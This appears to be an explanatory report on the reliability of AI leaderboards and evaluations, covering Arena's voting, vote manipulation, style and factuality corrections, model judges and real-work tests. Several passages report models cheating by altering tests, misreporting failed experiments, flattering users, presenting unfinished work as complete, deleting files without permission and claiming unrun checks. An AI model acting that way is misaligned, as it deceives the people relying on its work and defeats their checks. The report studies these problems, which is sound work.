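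Retired models can also distort Arena's ranking because visitors' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left in 2023 keeps a score earned mostly on other languages, and those contests still affect its opponents' scores. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. The share was modestly higher for open models (88 or 89%) than for proprietary ones (80%).

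To illustrate this, the researchers simulated four models and two kinds of task, with visitors moving from the first kind to the second. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers chose the models' strengths, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

### Training on Arena's questions

A developer could use the questions to train a model for the leaderboard. This should be harder than training for a fixed test because Arena's questions are always changing, but visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

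Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the versions on MMLU's exam questions and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. On ArenaHard, a model judge compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
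|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" gain. Arena objected that no person had voted on these answers, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. But ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena, so some gain on Arena is likely, though its size is unknown.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the improvement was specific to Arena, because MMLU scores did not rise. However, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and practice at answering chat requests might not help with those even if it made the model better at every kind of chat. Chat requests from another source would have been a better check.

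### What changed afterwards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, limit each developer to a stated number of variants, perhaps three at a time, and retire the same share of open and proprietary models. According to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis"*, the paper's senior author, Sara Hooker, answered some of Arena's objections on X and thanked its team for engaging. She told BetaKit that the paper had been "uncomfortable" to write. Its NeurIPS abstract keeps the main claims but no longer names the companies.

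Arena adopted some of the proposals. Its *LMArena Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, stated that all developers may test multiple variants and said Arena would publish a list of retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to release every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025.

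By April 2026, the rule on provisional scores had broadened. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies it to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. But the policy sets no fixed limit on variants, lets a developer withdraw one during testing, and sends the results of private tests only to the developer. It also provides for sharing "portions" of the data, a weaker commitment than the one from 2025. Although new votes correct for the luck in a best-of-27 score, readers of the leaderboard still can't find out how many variants a company tried.

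### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised the Arena result of one of its models, Maverick. Maverick had ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was different from the one people could download. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed the two were the same. They soon noticed that the public version lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on Arena.

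Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so that people could compare the answers. The experimental model's answers were longer and more engaging than the public version's. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version, which placed 32nd.

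Luck in choosing among private variants is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places. The tuning probably explains most of it, so the case resembles an experiment on the leaderboard in which a company changed how a model talked and voters moved it from the middle of the table to near the top. The comparison isn't clean, because Meta never published a full list of the differences between the two versions, and the experimental one may also have been better in other ways. Its voters were comparing real answers and presumably liked the ones they chose, but it was a mistake to use their votes to judge a different model.

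To address part of this problem, Arena now requires a company that wants its model listed before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a related problem in the same month, though no leaderboard was involved. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extravagant flattery, in which the chatbot praised hopeless business ideas and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

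In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because it made them all at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed.

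Before its release, the update had scored well on standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with it reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it released the update because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. Neither the benchmarks nor the average of users' reactions revealed a fault that some experienced testers had partly noticed by chatting with the model.

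The trial also relied on users' reactions, as the training had, so if users rewarded flattery in training, they were likely to reward it again in the trial. An independent check would need to measure something other than approval, such as whether the chatbot changes a correct answer when a user disagrees.

### Votes meant to mislead

In both cases, the people giving approval were sincere. Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate three kinds of manipulation by insincere participants: votes cast to help a chosen model, questions chosen because that model answers them well, and extra entries that take points from its rivals. All three exploit the resemblance between Arena's scores and the Borda count, a points-based election rule.

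Each method could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and the three together by up to 45. With dishonest votes alone, 42% of the models could rise more than ten places if up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the total, were false. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 false votes. Extra entries usually raised a model by one to seven places, although one model rose from 19th to 4th. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had more votes.

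Dishonest voters need to know which model they are voting for, but Arena hides the names. Fleisig and colleagues found that they could often identify a model from its answers. They were right more than 80% of the time for models with downloadable parameters, and less often for proprietary models, though still better than guessing.

The simulations added false votes directly to the data, so they did not test whether Arena would have caught them. Arena's 2025 policy lists checks for automated visitors, a daily limit on votes from each network address, statistical detection of suspicious voters, and a delay before new results appear. Arena also removes the most frequently repeated prompts and was planning optional user accounts. These measures make it harder to cast fake votes in large numbers. Singh and colleagues wanted a cap on private variants for other reasons, but extending it to public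 models would also make it harder to crowd the ranking with extra entries.

Selective questions are the hardest of the three to police because the votes can be honest. Suppose a company's model is unusually good at Korean, and the company encourages its Korean customers to visit Arena. They ask what they want to know and vote for the answer they prefer, and the model rises in the overall ranking. Separate rankings by language would show where the gain came from, but filtering out dishonest votes would not remove it.

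### How many false votes a ranking can bear

A site can report how many false votes it would take to overturn a result, instead of trying to catch every one. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose attaching this number to each claim that one model leads another. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if every vote were genuine. When Khosravi and Huo replayed 1.8 million Arena votes with a few hundred false ones added, these intervals supported some wrong orderings.

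The method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets a small part of it on model A before each contest with model B, at even odds. If A has no real advantage, the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. One forged vote can multiply the money by at most a fixed factor, such as 1.05. So if the money has grown far beyond twentyfold, the number of times it can be divided by 1.05 before falling to that level is the number of forged votes that the claim that A is better can withstand.

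For example, if A wins 6,000 of 10,000 contests, the claim that A is better withstands about 1,730 forged votes with bets of this size. This is slightly less than A's lead of 2,000 because the method also allows for chance. If A wins only 5,100, no choice of bet would certify the claim against even one forged vote. A claim withstands roughly half as many altered votes as added ones, because altering a genuine vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

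On the real Arena data, the lead of one clearly separated model over another withstood about 2,000 forged votes. But when Khosravi and Huo made claims about all pairs of models at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method can also allow for a developer that publishes only the best of many private variants, and the extra evidence this requires grows slowly with the number of variants. It can't correct for honest votes that favor the wrong qualities, as the thumbs-up votes for GPT-4o may have done. Khosravi and Huo examined five fixed benchmarks in the same way and could not certify the order of the top two models on any of them either.

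## Whether scores predict performance at real work

An employer can check a leaderboard by giving the top models some of the work it needs done and asking the people who would use the results to judge their quality. This is the most direct test of whether a score predicts how well a model does real work. Epoch AI, which publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, has tried this with tasks from its own work.

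### Epoch's own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, describes how a researcher there gave AI agents several of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then extended the exercise to other staff. By October, Mantell and Stewart reported, it had given six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the work against a rubric for each task, which listed what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

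*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, which Epoch graded by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable averaged about 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

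*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test could miss this kind of fault, because the experiment ran and produced output, and a reader had to understand its purpose to see that the results were wrong.

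Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may have met the easier items. Averages over rubric items also don't show how often a model gets a whole task right. If a task has 20 items and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the rest, it will meet all 20 about 2% of the time. That rises to 36% if it meets each item 95% of the time, and to 82% if it meets each item 99% of the time. Errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, so complete successes are more common than these calculations suggest, but they can still be rare. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria on its set of 91 office tasks but met every criterion on only 3% of them.

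### How much the 17-point gap shows

The gap between Fable and Astra is evidence that the index doesn't measure something Epoch needs from its staff. OpenAI's models add to that evidence because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored high on the index but averaged only 65% on the work tasks. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1's 166, and GPT-6.2 Astra was close to Fable 5.2's 174. Fable 5.1 also averaged 65% on the work in October, but Fable 5.2 improved on both the work and the index. These comparisons assume that Epoch's tasks were equally hard and its grading equally strict in both rounds.

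But the sample is small. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the average difference across 11 tasks would be about 17 points, the same as the gap. Six models are also too few to estimate how well the index predicts work scores in general. Even a correlation of 0.80 across six models would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

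Epoch's staff chose the tasks and set the standard, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. The choice of tasks also affects the finding that no model met the standard on any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops each task that models master, the models will always fail the remaining tasks.

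Still, when Epoch's staff say they would send a piece of work back, they are close to observing the real-work performance that a benchmark score is supposed to predict. A larger study with several employers could show how far their judgments generalise.

### Benchmarks made from paid work

Several groups have tried to get larger samples by turning paid work into benchmarks. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, at OpenAI, built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as animating a set of earbuds. APEX-Agents consists of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three in February 2026:

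| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Grading | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | Experts compare the output with a professional's | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | A model judge applies a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 29 hours | Experts compare the output with a freelancer's | 4% |

A claim that AI could do 74% of valuable office work would have had about as much support as a claim that it could do 4%. The 4% figure came from multimedia work, at which models were weak, and the models' software lacked some of the tools that freelancers use. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the figure has since risen to 15.8% of projects on which Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the freelancer, using better supporting software than earlier agents had.

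All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of results, whereas employees can ask what the client meant and have to know their company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but mainly for delegating separate tasks, not whole jobs. They add that little is known about how the experts compare outputs in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. An expert who judges as a paying customer would check whether the work is usable, while one who goes by appearance would repeat the errors of Arena's voters.

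Even evaluations based on work can disagree about which model is best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, in the same month that Epoch put it well behind Fable 5.2. Their 206 tasks come from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. But they found Astra weak at software engineering, so a trading firm and a software company could reasonably draw different conclusions from these results.

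### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare an automatic score with a human verdict on the same work. Coding benchmarks mark a program using the kind of tests programmers write, which run the program and check its output. In an open-source project, the maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they also care whether other people will be able to read and extend the code.

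In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared whether a model's code passed tests with whether it was ready to accept. It gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to accept, usually because it lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly formatted. METR estimated that code which passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task, so it could still save time.

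A larger comparison followed in March 2026, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. With this adjustment, a 34% acceptance rate for the models' changes would count as half.

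The study shows that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified overstated how much of its code these projects would have accepted without changes. It doesn't measure what current models can do with feedback, because the models it tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their code after a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor could.

### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure expresses scores in human working time, which is meant to give them a practical meaning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and having models attempt the same tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers, gives Claude Opus 4.5's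 horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes.

The model would fail half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly software engineering, so that figure doesn't mean it could replace a person for an afternoon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. That conclusion requires inferring performance at other work from programming tasks, much like inferring general reasoning ability from school mathematics.

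The measure also takes more human time as models improve. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 4,050 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the tasks would soon be too short again.

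On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but open-ended research remains difficult. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One paper is a very small sample, and many human researchers would also fail to match a published discovery.

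### Felt and measured speed

People who use a model at work can misjudge whether it helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed.

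The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial tested early-2025 tools used by developers who already knew their code well, so the result is no guide to the effect of AI today. The error in the developers' impressions is the more lasting result, because they were skilled and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. They may have judged by effort, since waiting for a model can feel easier than typing, but the trial doesn't establish the reason.

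METR began another trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers had kept tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated the benefit. METR thought a larger speed-up was likely and began changing the design. It has also tried estimating time savings from records of coding agents' sessions, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

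### Cheating on tests

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of a test. Unlike contamination, this happens during the test. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might change the program's tests so that the broken program passes. Suppose two models can each solve 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, and one cheats successfully on half of the other 40. That model scores 80 and the other scores 60, though it is no better at the work.

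METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. More recent models differ enormously in how often they do it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
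| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they don't show what share of any other benchmark's results is false. But if models differ this much elsewhere, cheating could change a ranking by inflating some scores far more than others. Scores inflated by cheating are unlikely to explain why Astra did worse than Fable at real work in Epoch's study, because Astra cheated least of all the models in Gray Swan's tests.

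Evaluators can reduce the effect of cheating on benchmark scores by reading a sample of transcripts and rejecting scores obtained by breaking the rules. An employer would want to know the cheating rate as well as the corrected score, because an agent that alters a test to pass it may do the same with a customer's software.

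## Corrected votes and model judges

Epoch's comparison of models at real work covered 11 tasks, while Arena collects millions of votes on questions people actually ask. Arena has therefore kept the votes and tried to correct their known faults. Many researchers have gone further and replaced the voters with model judges.

### Style control

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked level with much larger models on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Arena's founders asked whether the length and layout of the answers could explain these rankings.

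Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, for differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The odds of a win then follow

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + *g*₁ × length difference + *g*₂ × heading difference + *g*₃ × bold difference + *g*₄ × list difference

LMSYS estimated the four weights, *g*₁ to *g*₄, together with the models' scores. It divided each difference by the combined total for the two answers, so the length difference is 0.33 between a 40-token answer and a 20-token one, but only 0.02 between a 520-token answer and a 500-token one. It then put the four differences on a common scale so that their weights could be compared.

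Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded 0.031. If the common scale has the usual standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, compared with three to five points for each kind of formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the list term picked up part of the effect of length.

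The adjustment changed many ranks, some of which are shared:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The new order was closer to what users had told LMSYS, which makes the correction more believable, though their reports were anecdotal.

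LMSYS acknowledged that it had only observed votes and had not run an experiment. Each model has its own score, so style control estimates the effect of length mainly from contests in which a model wrote more or less than usual. But LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would then attribute some of the benefit of better reasoning to length and score the model too low. A randomised trial could show voters the same content at different lengths, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

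The correction also adjusts only for the features on its list. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models had become more expressive, and added emoji and emotional tone to the list in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Neither version adjusts for confident wording, which in experiments made raters miss factual errors.

### When presentation is part of the answer

Suppose someone asks how to change a tyre and gets two replies with the same instructions, one as a numbered list and the other as a dense paragraph. The list is easier to follow at the side of a road, so the person has good reason to vote for it. Yet style control would attribute part of the list's advantage to formatting and remove that part from the model's score.

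A style-controlled score estimates how often people would choose a model's answers if the competing answers had the same length and formatting. This is useful to a developer who can easily change the formatting, or to a company that will feed the answers into other software. The ordinary score may be more useful to someone who reads the answers as the model wrote them. Style control also gives each feature a single weight, which describes only the average voter, and voters differ about tables and emoji.

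Arena now writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", since a chatbot has to communicate well. It worries more that polished writing hides errors, and in July 2026 it began measuring errors directly.

### How the factuality ranking works

The factuality ranking covers ordinary text conversations and those in which models can search the web. Visitors have to switch it on, because the default ranking still uses votes without it. Arena calculates it in five steps:

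1. It draws a random sample of contests.
2. It breaks each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but an opinion on the president's performance does not, and neither does the age of a boy in an invented story.
3. A system of search agents, AI programs that look things up online, estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates against a set of verified claims, so that about 80% of claims rated at 80% should be true.
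4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. It finds the scores that best fit the votes and the factuality results together.

The last step minimises a combined loss, where a loss measures how badly the scores fit a set of results:

total loss = (1 − *w*) × loss on the votes + *w* × loss on the factuality results

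There is also a small penalty on extreme scores. The weight *w* is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking would depend only on votes, and at 100% only on factuality.

With two models, and with each loss averaged over its own contests, the combined win rate is a weighted average of the win rates on votes and on factuality. Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 40% of the factuality contests. Its combined win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, so its lead falls from about 70 rating points to 35. It would fall behind B only if it won less than 20% of the factuality contests. But if it had won only 52% of the votes, any factuality win rate below 44% would put it behind. The correction therefore matters most near the top of the leaderboard, where many models are almost level.

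Arena also has rules for answers that make no checkable claims. If only one answer makes such claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. If neither makes any, the contest counts only towards the votes. A model could therefore do well on factuality by saying very little, and Arena relies on voters to mark such answers down.

### What Arena found

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text contests and 40,000 search contests. In text contests, models made an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. With web search, they made nearly ten per answer, and 89% were true. If errors were independent, only about half of text answers with five claims would contain no false ones. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the real share is likely higher, but voters would still see false claims often.

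Across models, preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation, but voters may still care about truth. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy matters most to voters when an answer is bad, and many of Arena's models may now be accurate enough that other qualities decide the vote. Voters also dislike evasive answers, which score well on factuality. A long answer with many facts can win votes for being thorough while containing more errors than a short one.

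OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models generally rose or held steady as Arena gave factuality more weight. Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-source models also fell, though Mistral Medium 3.5 did not. OpenAI was the only developer whose main models became steadily more factual over time, while preference scores rose for nearly every developer. The older Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual.

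These results give developers information that votes alone did not. For example, the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than an earlier Grok 4, and a developer following only preference scores could miss that decline.

### What justifies the 25% weight

Because preference and factuality are so weakly related, the weight can decide which model comes first.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that a 25% weight is high enough to keep unfactual models from the top of the leaderboard while still respecting people's preferences. So Arena chose the weight for its effect on the ranking. It could instead be based on how much harm a false claim does, but that differs between someone checking a drug dose and someone who wants a birthday joke. No single weight suits both, and visitors can't set their own on the leaderboard. Arena did publish charts of how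 each model's score changes with the weight, so readers can see which models benefit from the default.

A second setting affects the balance as much as the 25% weight. Arena chose how large a gap in truthfulness counts as a clear win so that the factuality results vary as much as the votes do. A smaller threshold would turn small gaps into near-certain wins and give factuality more influence at the same 25% weight. Matching the two spreads is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that a typical gap in truthfulness matters as much to people as a typical difference in preference.

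The averaging involves a judgement too. Every claim in an answer counts equally, so a wrong publication date lowers the score as much as a wrong dose. An answer whose only claim is true also scores higher than one with nine true claims out of ten. Arena calls its fact-checking "very pedantic" and accepts that most people would prefer the fuller answer unless the stakes were extremely high.

### AutoEval

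A new model needs several days to collect enough votes for a reliable score. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has used AutoEval to predict the votes in the meantime. AutoEval uses a reward model, trained on millions of past votes, that gives each answer a single number.

To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts that other models have answered. The new model answers them, the reward model scores both answers, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability of winning. These predicted votes enter the usual ranking alongside the human votes on other models. The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

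Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The rank correlation with scores from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval ranked the better model higher over 90% of the time when two models were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. These pairwise results are stronger evidence than the correlation, which would be high for any method that could tell weak models from strong ones.

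However, "better" here means the model that people voted for. A reward model that predicts votes perfectly would also reproduce the voters' mistakes in mathematics and their tendency to favor confident errors. Because it learns from past votes, it may lag behind changes in taste, which Arena lists among the difficulties. Arena also suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before live testing. A developer with a hundred variants could then select the one that best suits Arena's voters without showing most of the variants to anyone.

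### Agent Arena and the Alignment Index

People increasingly give models whole jobs, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet, and few would sit through the same job twice to compare two agents. In Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, the user works with one agent, and Arena chooses the model behind it at random. The original ranking averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
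- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent fixed mistakes that the user pointed out
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Random assignment helps because, with enough sessions, each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks, so differences in the average outcome should come from the models. The users are also trying to get something done, so the old complaint that Arena's visitors were hobbyists testing chatbots doesn't apply to them.

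Random assignment makes comparisons fair only for outcomes that Arena can measure in every session, though, and Arena can measure recovery from a mistake only after the agent has made one. Suppose one agent makes many trivial mistakes and fixes nearly all of them, while another makes only a few hard ones and fixes half. The first will score higher on recovery, although most people would rather work with the second. Praise has a different weakness. It is another form of approval, so a flattering agent could earn more of it.

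The choice of signals can determine which model leads. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 158 ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. On task completion alone, Sonnet led with 1,346 and Fable had 1,338, so Fable's overall lead came from the other signals. Arena reports cost separately from the index, and Fable's median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet.

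Users can't complain about failures they don't notice, such as when an agent presents unfinished work as complete, which Arena has observed and calls "bluffing". In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to measure how closely agents follow people's intentions, covering 27 models and 90,000 sessions. It found that alignment was improving from one model generation to the next, but that even leading models had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran.

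Grok 4.7 was among the highest-scoring models on this index, but it cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests two months later. Both results may be right, because Arena observed ordinary work while Gray Swan chose scenarios to measure cheating. But a buyer who knew only that Grok 4.7 scored high on "alignment" could easily misjudge how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat.

### Arena's customers

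Arena chooses the weights and signals that affect models' rankings, and it also sells evaluations to the laboratories that make those models. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive sees it as competing "for the same dollar" as companies such as Scale AI and Surge, which help laboratories refine their models. Yupp, the only other start-up that had people choose between models in this way, closed in March 2026.

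Training on Arena's votes can help a model climb Arena's leaderboard. In October 2026 the company reported that training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million votes combined with explicit quality criteria raised it to second place in the live ranking. Singh and colleagues had shown a similar gain for text, but only as measured by a model judge.

None of this is evidence that Arena has ever chosen a weight to please a customer, and the factuality ranking was unflattering to several large laboratories. Still, the choices would be easier to trust if someone without a commercial interest made them, or if Arena always published the separate results so that readers could combine them differently.

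### Four assumptions about model judges

AutoEval's reward model learns from Arena's votes. Most researchers instead give a general-purpose language model two answers and instructions for judging them. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question four assumptions behind this practice: that model judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap.

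Researchers usually justify using a model judge in place of people by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues examined SummEval, a set of rated summaries that many researchers use to test judges. Its human raters saw five summaries at once and scored fluency, defined as the quality of individual sentences, from 1 to 5. Later researchers had model judges score fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or compare two summaries. One study gave no definition of fluency. A high correlation in such a study doesn't show that the judge and the people were rating the same thing.

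Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that model judges often use a different definition of a criterion from the one in their instructions, and confuse fluency with relevance. Human raters make similar mistakes. Model judges also favour answers for their position or length, and they can be fooled in ways that would not fool a person. In one study, small changes to harmful answers led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. In another, adding an apology was sometimes enough to fool the judge. A judge's written explanation may sound convincing without describing how the judge reached its verdict, and researchers have seldom checked whether it does.

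Using language models as judges at scale creates a circular problem, because developers also use them to produce training data and to reward good answers. A judge closely related to the model that produced the training data tends to favour models trained on that data. Scores can then rise because the judge and the model it scores have similar tendencies, without any improvement that a user would notice.

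Chehbouni and colleagues concede that model judges are generally cheaper than people, but they point to other drawbacks, including energy use and lost income for crowdworkers. They also recall that researchers once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable, and later found that the quality of its data had declined. They still see uses for model judges, such as sparing people from reading violent or traumatic material.

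### Judges that favour their own answers

In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, the model itself would choose them in 68%. This bias could hide real differences in quality. If people rated two models as equal and one of them judged the contests with the same bias, it would give itself 85% of the wins, a lead of about 300 points on Arena's scale.

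Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model could notice errors in a rival's answer that voters miss. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They found that the stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified because those answers were better, but harmful when those models were wrong. Arena's comparison can't separate justified from unjustified preference, because it uses human votes as the standard and those votes contain errors.

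Evaluators can avoid the most direct form of the bias by never letting a model judge its own answers, or by using several judges from different companies. Neither precaution corrects for preferences that the judges share. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models had been aligned. If every judge on a panel favors long, tidy answers, adding another such judge makes the score more reliable but not more valid.

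### The case for using them anyway

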